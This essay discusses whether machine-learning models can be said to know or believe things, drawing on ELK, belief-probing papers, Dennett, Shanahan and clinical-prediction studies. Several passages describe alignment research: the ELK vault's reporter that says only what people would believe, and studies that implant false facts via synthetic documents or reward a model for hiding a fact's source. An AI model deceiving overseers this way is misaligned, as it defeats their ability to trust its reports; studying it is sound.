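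The training method can favour one version over another. Trainers often add a small penalty on the sum of the squared weights to keep the weights small. The network that keeps single and double rooms apart has a sum of about 19.0, even when each unit is scaled to make the sum as low as possible. If the hidden units instead hold only multiples of the number of guests, the sum can be as low as 14.1, so training with this penalty tends towards that network. Whether a linear network contains the number of guests can therefore depend on how many hidden units it has and how the trainer penalised its weights, even when the predictions are the same.

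If the tasks depend on two quantities, even the narrowest suitable network can represent them in more than one way. Suppose that some of the hotel's supplies depend on the number of guests, some on the number of staff, and some on both. A linear network with two hidden units might compute the number of guests and the number of staff, or it might equally well compute the total number of people and the number by which guests outnumber staff. The analyst could print out every weight and still have no reason, from the predictions alone, to say that the network represents one pair rather than the other. This may be the sort of problem behind the conceptual question, raised in the 2022 reply, about what it means to know what these models know.

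### When an intermediate step is necessary

The ELK report infers the predictor's hidden knowledge from its accurate forecasts. The same inference fails for a linear network, because multiplying its layers together gives a single table of weights that makes the same predictions without any intermediate step. Accurate towel forecasts are therefore no evidence that a model has counted guests.

Networks that replace negative totals with zero don't generally reduce to a single table of weights. No weighted sum of x1 and x2 gives their product, so if a network built from such units gets all four XOR cases right, it must first have computed something other than a weighted sum of the inputs. This is a better reason to treat hidden layers as special, but it puts the boundary at the first nonlinear hidden layer, which excludes the fully linear network that the 2022 reply included.

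The XOR network also slightly resembles the vault. Its output is the same whether both inputs are +1 or both are −1, but its hidden values differ. In the vault, the camera can show a diamond because the diamond is there or because someone has faked the picture. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, the Alignment Research Center's follow-up to the ELK report, describes the task as telling these two situations apart.

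Anyone can tell the XOR network's two cases apart by looking at the inputs, without using the hidden layer. People can also look at the vault's planned actions, but the actions are too complicated for them to follow. A nonlinear hidden layer is therefore not enough to hide a fact from a trainer, because the trainer may be able to work it out from the inputs.

Even when a task requires some intermediate step, a model's success doesn't show which one it used. A network that computes XOR correctly could be using any of the six solutions. Experimenters can examine a small network's hidden values to find out which, but the vault's owner has no such list of possible solutions to check against.

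## The view that knowing requires something like belief

Dretske and many other philosophers think of knowledge as a kind of belief. On their view, a model knows a fact only if it has an internal state that marks the fact as true and helps determine what the model does next. A hidden value that equals the number of guests in a hotel is not enough, because a network can have such a value without taking anything to be true about the hotel.

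Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, proposed four conditions for a language model's internal state to count as something like belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. These are conditions for belief, not knowledge, so a model could meet all four and still be wrong about a particular claim.

### Why we can't just ask for a bet

To find out whether someone thinks rain is more likely than snow, we can offer them a choice between a dollar if it rains and a dollar if it snows. To find out how likely they think rain is, we can pay them by the Brier score. Someone who announces a probability x gets 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if it rains and 1 − x² dollars if it doesn't. If they really think the probability is p, they expect to receive

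1 − p(1 − p) − (x − p)².

This is highest when x = p. Someone who thinks rain is 70% likely expects 79 cents for saying so and only 70 cents for claiming to be certain.

The method relies on the person wanting the money. A language model can't collect it, and Herrmann and Levinstein doubt that a model would care about money even if it had a bank account. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, add that it is hard to justify assuming a model has any particular preferences. The rain contest avoided this problem because its scoring only measured how good the forecasts were and didn't have to give anyone a reason to be sincere.

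Training penalises a language model using the same kind of rule, but applies it to the model's predictions of the next piece of text. If most writers repeat a mistake, the model does best by predicting the mistake.

Herrmann and Levinstein also thought that language models did too little for anyone to work out their beliefs from behaviour, since they only produced text and made no long-term plans. That argument is weaker now that people use them as agents. Herrmann and Levinstein propose looking inside the models instead, because researchers can examine a model in ways that they can't examine a brain. Researchers can read every internal value, change one and watch the output, then start again from exactly the same state.

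### The four conditions

If a model's beliefs help explain why it is good at its tasks, most of them should be true. **Accuracy** requires the state, as read by a probe, to match the facts on questions we expect the model to get right. The test uses settled claims, such as "Paris is in France". Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring only that beliefs be reasonable given the training data, but that is much harder to check.

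A model trained only on consistent falsehoods could fail the accuracy condition while meeting the others. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) created a similar case on a small scale by training language models on tens of thousands of invented documents written as if a false claim were true, such as that cakes bake best at 450°F. Unless the claim contradicted basic science or history, the models mostly relied on it in related tasks and defended it in argument, and a probe classified it as true. A single false belief doesn't make a model fail the accuracy condition, though having mostly false beliefs would.

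**Coherence** concerns how beliefs fit together. A model that believes Paris is in France should disbelieve that it isn't, and rewording the claim shouldn't change whether the model believes it. The model should also have beliefs about combinations of claims, such as "Paris is in France and Proust was French", and its degrees of belief should obey the rules of probability. Otherwise it would be unclear what the model believed. We can test coherence without knowing which claims are true. Nobody knows whether the Milky Way has an even number of stars, but a model's probabilities for "even" and "odd" should add up to 1.

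In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on plain factual statements were almost perfect from the fourth layer of a language model. On negated versions of those statements, probes from layers 4 to 10 almost always ranked false statements above true ones. A signal that "Paris" and "France" go together, whether or not the sentence contains "not", would produce this pattern. Such a signal could be accurate on plain statements, work in every subject and affect the output, but it would not be coherent. The problem disappeared in the middle layers, so the result also depends on which layers researchers probe.

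**Uniformity** requires the same state, read in the same way, to work across subjects. A probe trained on claims about cities should also work on claims about numbers. Herrmann and Levinstein call this a pragmatic requirement because it is meant to make the state useful to the people studying the model. It matters a great deal for facts the trainer doesn't know, because nobody can check the probe's reading of them directly. The main reason to trust such a reading is that the same state has given correct readings on many other subjects.

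*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports probes that mostly failed this test. Most pairs of probes used directions in the model's internal values that were more than 60 degrees apart, although probes trained on general-knowledge questions worked on one another's questions. A model could mark true claims about biology in one way and true claims about history in another, and still be accurate and coherent in both subjects and use both markings. Herrmann and Levinstein would grant that such a model had beliefs in some sense, but not that it had a single belief-like representation.

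**Use** requires the state to guide what the model does, as beliefs guide people. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine asking a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple into the rain. Researchers then shift its internal state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false. If the model now recommends the newspaper, it was probably using that state. A state that marks claims as true or false could meet the other three conditions but fail this one if nothing later in the model depended on it, as with the unused hidden unit added to the XOR network.

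Use is also the hardest condition to test thoroughly, because we don't know what else the model combines with its beliefs. For example, true beliefs are as useful to a liar as to an honest adviser, but the two will give different answers.

All four conditions come in degrees, and Herrmann and Levinstein set no threshold for meeting them. They also leave open whether any language model has a state that meets them. If none does, they think talk of a model's beliefs would be much less useful. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) provides some encouraging evidence on coherence: the probabilities its probes read from models generally needed only modest changes to become consistent.

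### Applying the conditions to simpler models

Suppose we code wet days as 1 and dry days as 0 and fit a line that predicts the code from air pressure. We can read its forecast as the probability of a wet day and compare it with the weather, so we can test accuracy even for linear regression. However, coherence is a very weak test when there is only one output. We get the probability of a dry day by subtracting the forecast from 1, so the two always add up to 1. The line can break only the rule that probabilities lie between 0 and 1, for example by forecasting 1.1 on a day of unusually low pressure.

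With more outputs, there are more ways to be incoherent, but regression avoids many of them automatically. Suppose we fit four lines to the same records, for "wet", "windy", "wet and windy" and "wet or windy". On any day, the codes for the first two add up to the same total as the codes for the last two. Least squares, the usual fitting method, preserves sums like this, so for any pressure

P(wet) + P(windy) = P(wet and windy) + P(wet or windy).

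This would hold even if pressure had nothing to do with the weather, so it is no evidence that the lines share a view of the weather. The other two conditions can't be tested yet, because a line covers only one subject and has no state between its input and its output that marks a claim as true.

A decision tree is a harder case. When a day reaches a leaf labelled "wet", the leaf determines the prediction, and moving the day to a leaf labelled "dry" would change it, so in that sense the tree uses the leaf. But Herrmann and Levinstein have in mind a marking that the model combines with other information to work out its output, and the leaf's label is already the output.

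The tests higher up the tree are better candidates for something like belief. Once a day has passed the test "pressure is below 1,000", that result determines which test comes next. The result can be wrong if the barometer is wrong, but it only repeats something about the input and isn't inferred from it. So we can test, in a limited way, whether a tree uses a state, but the states that guide its later steps are not conclusions that anyone would need to discover.

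Decision trees can be coherent. If a leaf stores the shares of past days that were wet, windy and both, those shares obey the rules of probability because they come from counting the same days. Yamin and colleagues checked a less automatic kind of coherence in medical cases. Suppose a model estimates that 30% of patients have high blood pressure, and puts the risk of a disease at 20% for them and 10% for everyone else. For a patient whose blood pressure it hasn't seen, it should put the risk at 0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 10% = 13%. The language models typically broke this rule by much more than a random forest, which averages the predictions of many trees. The forest had an advantage because it was trained on the true frequencies. Coherence alone is a poor guide to belief, since few people would conclude from this result that the forest had more beliefs than the language models.

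A kernel method computes the new case's similarity to each stored case before it makes a prediction, and changing one of these scores can change the prediction. But a similarity score isn't true or false in the way that a claim is, so we can learn little about belief from kernel methods that we can't learn from regression.

We can fully test whether a small neural network uses what it computes. The XOR network computes whether its inputs agree, and the earlier intervention on its hidden units showed that its answer depends on the result.

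Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, found something closer to belief in a one-layer transformer. They trained it on sequences of two subjects, each followed by an attribute, like "capital of France, Paris; Churchill's nationality, British". The attributes were either both correct or both random, so a network that can tell that the first is wrong should be less confident about the second. If there are very many possible attributes and half the sequences are correct, distinguishing correct sequences from random ones can reduce the network's loss by up to 1 bit on each prediction of the second attribute.

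The network first memorised the facts, then learned to tell correct sequences from incorrect ones. When the first attribute is correct, parts of the network's internal values for the subject and the attribute cancel, leaving a smaller total. A later step rescales the values to a standard size, which magnifies what is left and makes the next prediction more confident. This internal state therefore marks a claim as true and affects what the network does. But "true" here only means usual in the training data. The sequences also contain no "not" or "and", so most of the coherence requirement doesn't apply.

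Researchers can test for uniformity only in a model that covers several subjects. A small network trained on a few different tasks would allow a limited test, but only a large language model can process claims about almost any subject, including claims that are reworded, negated or combined. Of the five kinds of model, it is the first on which researchers can test all four conditions in full.

### Do the conditions apply only to sentences?

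Herrmann and Levinstein describe the belief-like state as a tag on sentences. One could object that this description excludes simple models, frogs and dogs by definition.

A network can hold probabilities about the world without handling any sentences. In *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024), researchers trained a transformer on symbols produced by a process that moves between three hidden states. An ideal observer who knew how the process worked, but saw only the symbols, would update the probabilities of the three states after each symbol. Because the probabilities add up to 1, each set corresponds to a point in a triangle, and the points this observer could reach form a fractal. The researchers found this fractal in the transformer's internal values. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025)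 notes that the same kind of pattern occurs in recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time.

Accuracy makes sense for such a network because we can compare its probabilities with the ideal observer's. Part of coherence also makes sense, and researchers could test use by changing the network's internal values. The objection is stronger against uniformity and the logical side of coherence, because we can't tell whether a network that deals with one process and can't combine claims would meet these conditions.

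Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, thought that language misleads us about belief. Sentence-like beliefs may be a special case, but people put their beliefs into words so often that we easily think of all beliefs as sentences stored in the head.

### Can behaviour alone show belief?

Dennett also denied that we need to find beliefs inside a system. *Intentional Systems* (Dennett 1971) describes three ways to predict a chess computer's moves. We could calculate what its circuits will do, follow its program, or assume that it wants to win and work out the best move given what it knows about the board. Dennett calls the third the intentional stance. By 1981 he held that if we can reliably predict a wide range of a thing's behaviour this way, it is a believer in the fullest sense. He applied the stance even to clams and thermostats.

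Dennett's own account of when the intentional stance is useful suggests that the rain line doesn't believe tomorrow will be wet, even if a thermostat can believe that the room is warm enough. The stance is useful when we doubt that we can predict a system from its design, and anyone can predict the line's output from its two numbers. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* adds that an animal looks for food in many different ways that no single chemical explanation covers. A single mechanism explains everything a thermostat does, so talk of its beliefs adds nothing. By this standard, we don't need to attribute beliefs to the XOR network or a small tree either, but we might need to for a large transformer.

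Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether belief helps predict what language models do. They asked each model 16 questions about each of hundreds of cases, such as whether a patient had kidney disease or whether a player in the party game Werewolf was the werewolf. Some questions asked for a probability and others for a decision or a bet. For example, a bet that wins two points or loses one is worth taking if the chance of winning is above a third. They inferred a single number, the model's degree of belief, from its answers to one kind of question and used it to predict its answers to the other kind. The predictions put about 80% to 95% of pairs of cases in the right order for the strongest models, but were much worse for weaker models.

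This is good evidence that strong models' answers are coherent, but the rain line could pass the same test. If we added a rule that turned its forecast into bets, one number would predict every bet perfectly. Dennett could reply that the line is so simple that we don't need the intentional stance to predict it. That reply makes belief depend partly on how easily people can predict a system by other means, so a model could lose its beliefs when researchers worked out how it computes its answers.

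Some of the beliefs in Smolin and Wilder's results may belong to a single conversation rather than to the trained model. When they had two models reason about the same case several times, about half of the variation in the probabilities came from which line of reasoning the model happened to write.

Herrmann and Levinstein accept that many theories of belief don't require internal representations, but they look inside models because behaviour can be poor evidence. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, show how this can happen. They trained a model to act on any fact placed in a special part of its instructions. On simple questions, the model acted on a new false fact without mentioning its source in 86% of answers, up from 9%. They then rewarded the model for not mentioning the source, which made this measure harder to trust, because a model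 that had only learned to pretend to believe the facts would also earn the reward. So they also checked how strongly words such as "false" and "wrong" showed up in the model's internal values. The signal was strong when the original model processed a false fact, but not when the trained model did.

Challenging a model can sometimes reveal more than looking inside it. Slocum and colleagues found that models told a false fact in their instructions often dropped it when challenged, while models trained on invented documents usually kept it. A standard probe classified the fact as true in both cases, missing this difference.

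Relying on behaviour has a further limit when the trainer doesn't know the fact in question. Dennett's method is to credit a system with the relevant truths its experience has made available to it, then predict what it will do. A trainer who lacks one of those truths can't credit the model with it. They can still say that a chess program knows a winning move without knowing the move, because they can see that it keeps winning. But in the diamond vault, a reporter that tells the truth and one that only says what people would believe behave identically in every case people can check, so the trainer would need evidence from inside the model to tell them apart.

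## The view that models are instruments and only people know

On this view, every trained model is an instrument like a thermometer. It can carry information its trainer lacks, but that information becomes knowledge only when a person learns it. If the thermometer outside a mountain hut reads −12°C while everyone inside is asleep, the reading carries information about the air, but nobody knows how cold it is until somebody looks. Someone who holds this view can accept that a language model has an internal state that marks claims as true and guides its output, and still deny that the model knows anything.

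One argument for this view is that a simple model differs little from a thermometer. The maker of a glass thermometer marks its scale by noting the height of the liquid in melting ice and in boiling water and drawing a straight line between the two points. The scale is a fitted line with a slope and an intercept, like a line used to forecast rain from air pressure. If the thermometer doesn't know the temperature, it is hard to see why the forecasting line would know about the rain. A decision tree adds tests and a neural network adds multiplications, but nobody can point to the addition that turns an instrument into something that knows.

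The view also easily handles the case of Flint's sunken ship. The crew knew the coast, and anyone who recovered the chart could learn the coast from it, but the chart itself never knew it. The rock in orbit and the chemistry textbook need no special treatment either, because neither is a person.

People know things, even though no single cell turns an embryo into someone who does. Anyone who holds that only people know things therefore has to say what people have that models lack. One answer is responsibility. Koskinen's *We Have no Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science* draws on work arguing that scientists can trust only agents who can answer for their choices. If a thermometer is wrong, we complain to its maker. This explains why we don't trust a model as we trust a colleague, but it doesn't show that models know nothing, since a small child who can't answer for anything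 may still know that it is raining. Another answer is that people can check what they say against the world.

### Does a language model only predict words?

*Talking About Large Language Models* (Shanahan, 2022) gives the best-known version of this view. Shanahan argues that the bare model, meaning the trained network without the chat program around it, "doesn't 'really' know anything" because all it does is predict sequences. If we give the model the words "The first person to walk on the Moon was", then according to Shanahan we are really asking which words are likely to come next, given the text that people have written. The model produces "Neil Armstrong" in the same way that it produces "little star" after "Twinkle twinkle", even though the first answer depends on a real event and the second only on a rhyme.

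Shanahan argues that even if a model knows which words follow which, knowing that "Burundi" tends to follow "The country to the south of Rwanda is" is different from knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda. Otherwise, anyone who knew that "little" follows "Twinkle, twinkle" would know that twinkle twinkle little, which makes no sense.

Shanahan thinks nothing counts as a belief about the world unless whoever holds it can update it on evidence from the world. A person who answers "Burundi" to a question can look at a map, ask a friend or go there, and then change their mind. A bare model can't do any of this, so Shanahan concludes that its internal mechanisms "cannot in themselves be sensitive to the truth". The model can still contain knowledge in the way an encyclopedia does, and a trainer who lacks an answer it contains is like someone who owns an encyclopedia but hasn't read it.

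Herrmann and Levinstein's earlier paper, *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), objects that this argument confuses a system's goal with the means it uses. An investor may care only about profit but still have beliefs about companies, because those beliefs help to make the profit. Likewise, keeping track of what is true may help a model predict the next word. The paper also points out that people track the truth in some matters, even though evolution selected them for leaving descendants, not for believing truths.

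The objection shows that a word predictor could track truth, but not that any does. *Still No Lie Detector* accepts that true beliefs don't help in some settings and concludes that the question is largely empirical. The one-layer transformer that learned to tell correct sequences from random ones is some evidence that learning to predict can lead a model to track truth, though a sceptic can answer that it tracked only what was usual in its training data. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues that any beliefs language models may have are about which pieces of text go together.

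We may not have to choose between the two descriptions. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) point out in *Deflating Deflationism* that explaining someone's behaviour in terms of neurons doesn't usually rule out explaining it in terms of beliefs. Finding the next word after "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" is both a prediction problem and a logic problem. They add that "it predicts the next word" fits any output a model produces, so it does little to help us predict what the output will be. They accept that the two explanations sometimes compete. If a model's output includes a claim to have conscious experiences, its training on people's descriptions of their own experiences may be enough to explain the claim.

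These replies show that we can't infer a model's ignorance from how it was trained, but they don't address Shanahan's other requirement. A bare model might track the truth very well and still be unable to check whether something is true.

### How Shanahan's view has changed

Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, read Shanahan as reducing language models to word prediction. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), Shanahan rejected that reading and regretted having invited it. His original paper was about when it is appropriate to use words like "belief", not about what models ultimately are. We ordinarily use that word when someone finds something out and acts differently as a result. A simple chatbot can't go and see whether a pot is full of water. Shanahan thinks we need less caution in talking about a system's beliefs as engineers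 add cameras, web searches and robot bodies.

Shanahan has since become even less resistant to saying that language models have beliefs, and now attaches fewer qualifications, according to ChainCatcher's *Key Takeaways* (2026), a rough translation of a talk at University College London in May 2026.

Shanahan does not hold that only people can know things. On Shanahan's account, a system comes closer to having beliefs by gaining contact with the world, which extra parameters alone don't provide. Adam, a robot that studied yeast genes in the 2000s, had much of this contact. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) describes how Adam stored rival hypotheses in logic, chose experiments to decide between them, carried them out with laboratory equipment and revised the hypotheses' probabilities. A bare language model has far more parameters than Adam but can't run an experiment.

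King credits the robot scientist Adam with discovering new scientific knowledge. On a strict instrument view, the discovery happened later, when a person read the results. Contact with the world can't easily be the reason, since Adam had it too. A defender could instead appeal to responsibility, or stipulate that only people can have knowledge.

The computer scientist Rahul Santhanam suggested at a 2024 discussion in Oxford that a chess computer can know the best move (Storrs-Fox, *'How To Think About Large Language Models' with Professor Murray Shanahan*). Anyone who holds that only people know things has to deny this, even when the computer beats everyone in the room.

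### Right answers for the wrong reasons

If only people know things, a model can add to knowledge only if someone who reads its output comes to know that the output is true. Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, argues that the reader may not know this even if the model is reliable.

If you look at a stopped clock that shows 8:14 and by luck it is 8:14, your belief is true, and clocks are usually good evidence, but you don't know the time. Vandenburgh compares this with a model that detects Covid in chest X-rays. The hospital that trained it took healthy examples from one collection and Covid examples from another. The collections also differed in how much space the images showed above the patients' shoulders, and the model learned to use that difference. It scores very well on held-out images from the same two collections, so it could win a forecasting contest against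 the hospital's doctors. But doctors who believe its diagnosis are relying partly on how the patient stood.

High accuracy can also come from the rarity of a disease. Vandenburgh mentions a disease found in 2% of patients and a model that rarely reports it. Suppose there are 10,000 patients, of whom 200 are ill. One model flags 100 patients without regard to whether they are ill, so on average it flags two of the ill ones. A second model really does detect the disease, though imperfectly:

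| | Flags at random | Detects the disease |
|---|---|---|
| Patients flagged | 100 | 250 |
| Ill patients flagged | 2 | 180 |
| Ill patients missed | 198 | 20 |
| Correct reports | 97.0% | 99.1% |
| Chance that a flagged patient is ill | 2% | 72% |
| Chance that an unflagged patient is ill | 2% | 0.2% |

The first model is right about 97% of patients, but its reports contain no information about who is ill. A doctor who believes its all-clear is right 98% of the time, as often as a doctor who tells every patient they are healthy without looking at the report.

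To explain what is missing, Vandenburgh uses a condition philosophers call safety. A belief is safe if it would still be true in similar situations where the person would hold it. The belief about the stopped clock is unsafe because the clock would also show 8:14 at 8:15. For models, Vandenburgh suggests that a situation counts as similar if it is likely enough given the model's output. If the limit is 1%, the second model's all-clear is safe, but the first model's is unsafe because 2% of the patients who get it are ill.

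A limit of this kind can't be the whole explanation. If the disease affected only 0.5% of patients, a model that flagged people at random would also pass. So would your belief that your ticket will lose a million-ticket lottery, which Dretske denied you could know. The model's report must also depend on whether the patient is ill.

Still, a model doesn't have to ignore everything irrelevant. In one of Vandenburgh's examples, a model has to report whether x is 0 or 1, and it also receives an irrelevant input y, which can be 0 or 1. It computes x + 0.3xy and reports 1 if the result is above 0.5. The calculation uses y, but the report is right in all four cases. To find out whether an irrelevant feature does harm, we have to change it and see whether the model makes mistakes. Researchers did this with Covid detectors by combining healthy lungs with backgrounds from Covid patients' images, and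 the detectors did worse.

Whether a reader gains knowledge from a model can also depend on where they use it. Suppose a Covid detector mistakes SARS, another lung infection, for Covid. In a hospital with almost no SARS, a doctor can learn from it that a patient has Covid. In a hospital with many SARS patients, the same correct report about the same patient would not give the doctor knowledge, because the patient could easily have had SARS. The model is the same in both hospitals. This fits the instrument view, which holds that we should ask what a reader can learn from a model rather than what the model knows.

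Philosophers who judge a belief by how reliable its source is could reply that the X-ray model's fault matters only if it causes errors in practice. They can also explain much of what is wrong with the random flags, since 98% of them are false alarms. But a trainer can't tell in advance at which hospitals a shortcut will fail, so even someone who cares only about reliability has reason to test for one.

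### Michie's three grades

A doctor who learns from a model that one patient is ill has to consult it again for the next patient. The doctor would gain more by learning the rule behind the diagnoses. In 1988, the British artificial intelligence researcher Donald Michie proposed three grades of machine learning that reflect this difference. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) describes them. In weak machine learning, a system predicts better as it gets more data. In strong machine learning, it also represents what it has learned in symbols. In ultra-strong machine learning, it also teaches this to a person, who then does better than someone who has studied only the training data.

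According to *Learning to Play* (2026), most modern machine learning reaches only the weak grade. This includes AlphaGo, the program that beat leading players of the board game Go. That seems right for AlphaGo but too harsh for language models. In *Connecting the Dots*, language models that had learned a function could often write it as a line of code.

The strong grade is hard to apply because almost any model can meet it on a generous reading. The printed weights of a network with a billion parameters are symbols that together specify exactly what it computes, but nobody could learn anything from reading them. The ultra-strong grade avoids this problem by testing people. *Survey of explainable machine learning with visual and granular methods beyond quasi-explanations* (2020) reports a 2018 definition that makes the test precise. A rule's comprehensibility to a group of people is their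 average accuracy on new cases after they have studied the rule briefly and can no longer see it. If they could still see the rule, they might do well by following it without having learned anything.

An experiment could use the thousand records with two relevant columns and twenty irrelevant ones. The experimenters recruit people who don't know the planted rule and divide them at random into a taught group and a control group. Both groups get the records and an hour to study, but only the taught group gets the model's statement of what it has learned. The experimenters then take everything away and ask both groups about new cases.

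With so many pairs of columns to consider, most people in the control group would probably score little better than the 50% expected from guessing. Someone who had read "the answer is +1 when the first two columns match" could get every case right. With a less obvious rule, the gap between the groups might be small enough to be luck. If each group has thirty people and their scores have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, the standard error of the gap is about 4 points, so a lead of 10 points would be fairly convincing.

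The control group represents a trainer who has studied the data without help. If the taught group does better, its members have learned something from the model that people like the trainer did not learn from the same records in the same time. Even someone who thinks no model knows anything can then agree that the people in the taught group have new knowledge.

The experiment doesn't show that the model used the rule it stated, but on the instrument view this doesn't matter as long as people learn something true. People can also learn from a model's examples when it states no rule, as chess grandmasters did from the moves of the program AlphaZero.

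A failure to teach is harder to interpret, because the rule may be too complicated for anyone to learn, the explanation may be bad, or an hour may be too short. Ai found in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (2020) that a bad explanation can even leave people worse off than no explanation. A failure therefore shows only that a particular explanation did not teach a particular group in the time they had, and a clearer explanation of the same model might succeed.

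## Does outdoing the source of the labels count? Regression and random features

The four views first disagree about whether making fewer errors amounts to knowing more. If it does, a model that beats a forecaster in a fair test knows more than that forecaster. This is hardest to accept when the forecaster supplied the model's labels, because the model is then more accurate than the only answers it was given. Psychologists had found such cases by 1970, using only linear regression.

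### Formulas against clinicians

In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, which compared two ways to make a forecast from facts about a person. In the clinical method, a trained person considers the facts and forms a judgement. In the statistical method, a clerk puts numbers into a formula or looks them up in a table. Meehl counted 16 to 20 relevant studies, depending on how strictly they were chosen. In all but one, the formula was about as accurate as the clinician or more so, according to the extracts in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*.

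One of these studies compared a formula with counsellors at forecasting the grades of 162 first-year students at the University of Minnesota. The formula used only each student's school rank and aptitude test score, with weights fitted to earlier students. The counsellors had both numbers, several more tests, an eight-page form about each student and an interview. Among the men, the formula's forecasts correlated at 0.45 with the actual grades, against 0.35 for the counsellors. Among the women, the figures were 0.70 and 0.69. Meehl did not count either gap as significant, but the counsellors' extra information had given them no advantage over the formula.

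In another study, the sociologist Ernest Burgess predicted whether prisoners would stay out of trouble on parole by counting how many of 21 facts were in each prisoner's favour. Two prison psychiatrists also made predictions, but they could set doubtful cases aside, while the count covered everyone. When the psychiatrists predicted success, they were right 85% and 80% of the time, compared with 76% for the count. When they predicted failure, they were right 30% and 51% of the time, compared with 69% for the count.

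The pattern held over the following decades. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, collected 136 studies. The formula was clearly better in 64 of them, the clinicians in 8, and the two were about equal in the other 64. No study gave the formula more information than the clinicians had. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, offers a theoretical justification for the result when there are few possible outcomes, the facts are machine-readable, and predictions are scored by the average over many cases.

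These formulas were more accurate than trained people, but that doesn't show that a model can outdo the source of its labels. The Minnesota formula learned from the grades that earlier students actually got, and a prediction can at best match those grades. Testing whether a model can outdo its label source required training one on the clinicians' own judgements.

### Models of the clinicians themselves

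In *Man Versus Model of Man*, Lewis Goldberg (1970) considered a psychologist at a suicide prevention centre who judges each caller's risk but seldom learns what happened afterwards. Too few outcomes are known to fit a formula to them, so Goldberg proposed fitting a regression to the psychologist's judgements and using it in the psychologist's place.

To test the idea, Goldberg needed cases with known answers. Meehl had collected the scores of 861 psychiatric patients on 11 scales of a personality questionnaire, the MMPI. Their hospitals and clinics had diagnosed each of them as clearly psychotic or clearly neurotic. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists had rated every patient's scores on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic. For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted 11 weights that predicted that psychologist's ratings, without using the diagnoses. Only then did he compare the ratings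 and the models' predictions with the diagnoses:

| Correlation with the diagnosis | Psychologists | Linear models of them |
|---|---|---|
| Least accurate | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Typical | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Most accurate | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| Average of all 29 psychologists' ratings | 0.35 | 0.33 |

Twenty-five of the 29 models were more accurate than the psychologists they imitated. The share was the same when Goldberg fitted the models to half of the patients and tested them on the other half. When he fitted them to only a tenth of the patients, the models were still more accurate in 72% of the comparisons on the rest.

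The models outperformed the psychologists by only small margins, and a regression fitted directly to the diagnoses reached 0.46. But it is odd that the models did better at all, because their only information about the diagnoses came from the psychologists' ratings.

Goldberg explained the result with an equation that splits a psychologist's accuracy into parts:

model's accuracy = G × Rₑ

psychologist's accuracy = G × Rₑ × Rₛ + a nonlinear part

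G is the correlation between the predictions of the psychologist's weights and those of the best possible weights. Rₑ measures how well the best weights predict the diagnosis, and Rₛ measures how closely the psychologist's ratings follow the psychologist's own weights. The nonlinear part is the skill a weighted sum can't express, such as noticing that two scores matter only in combination.

For the typical psychologist, G was 0.68 and Rₑ was 0.46, and multiplying them gives the model's 0.31. Rₛ was 0.77, so departures from the weights lowered the psychologist's accuracy by about 0.07. The nonlinear part raised it by about 0.05, slightly less than the loss.

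The last row of the table fits the same account. When Goldberg averaged the ratings of all 29 psychologists, most of their individual slips cancelled out. A linear model fit the averaged ratings closely, with an Rₛ of 0.89, so there was little inconsistency for it to remove. But it still omitted the nonlinear part of the ratings, so it did slightly worse than the ratings themselves.

### Why a fit can beat its labels

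A worked example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that the right answer in each case is a weighted sum of ten features, which are unrelated to one another and have a variance of 1. A labeller uses exactly the right weights but adds a random slip to each answer:

y = w₁x₁ + … + w₁₀x₁₀ + ε

The slips ε are independent and also have a variance of 1, so the labeller's average squared error is 1.

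Now fit the ten weights to 1,000 of these labels by least squares. In matrix form, the errors in the fitted weights are (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀε, where X is the table of features. With unrelated features, XᵀX is close to 1,000 times the identity matrix. Each fitted weight is therefore off by an average of the slips, with a variance of about 1/1,000. On a new case, the ten errors together add

10 × 1/1,000 = 0.01

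to the average squared error. The model is a hundred times more accurate than the labeller, on this measure, after training on nothing but the labeller's answers.

The model needs far fewer than 1,000 labels to outdo their source. If the features follow a normal distribution, the model's average squared error with n labels is exactly 10/(n − 11) times the source's, so the model matches the source at 21 labels and does better on average with more.

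Fitting a model to the labels does not remove mistakes in the labeller's weights. Suppose the labeller also gives an irrelevant eleventh feature a weight of 0.5. This adds 0.25 to the labeller's error, for a total of 1.25. The fit removes the random slips but learns the false weight along with the true ones, so its error is about 0.26. With a million labels the error would still be 0.25. Goldberg quotes a 1965 warning that if judges share a misconception about some piece of information, a model of them will reproduce it.

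Misconceptions that differ between labellers do shrink when one model is fitted to all their labels. If ten labellers provide equal numbers of labels and each overrates a different feature by 0.5, the model overrates each feature by only 0.05. Its error is then 10 × 0.05² = 0.025, a tenth of the 0.5² = 0.25 that each labeller's own misconception causes.

In the first version of the example, the labeller already had the right weights. The model's weights are slightly wrong, and it makes fewer errors than the labeller only because it applies them consistently. A labeller who wrote down the true weights and used a calculator would be more accurate than the model. But the errors in the labels could instead come from a faulty instrument that measures something nobody has a rule for. The arithmetic would be the same, but the trainer would now have ten weights that nobody had before. So we can't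 tell from a count of errors whether a model has learned something new or has only applied somebody's rule more consistently.

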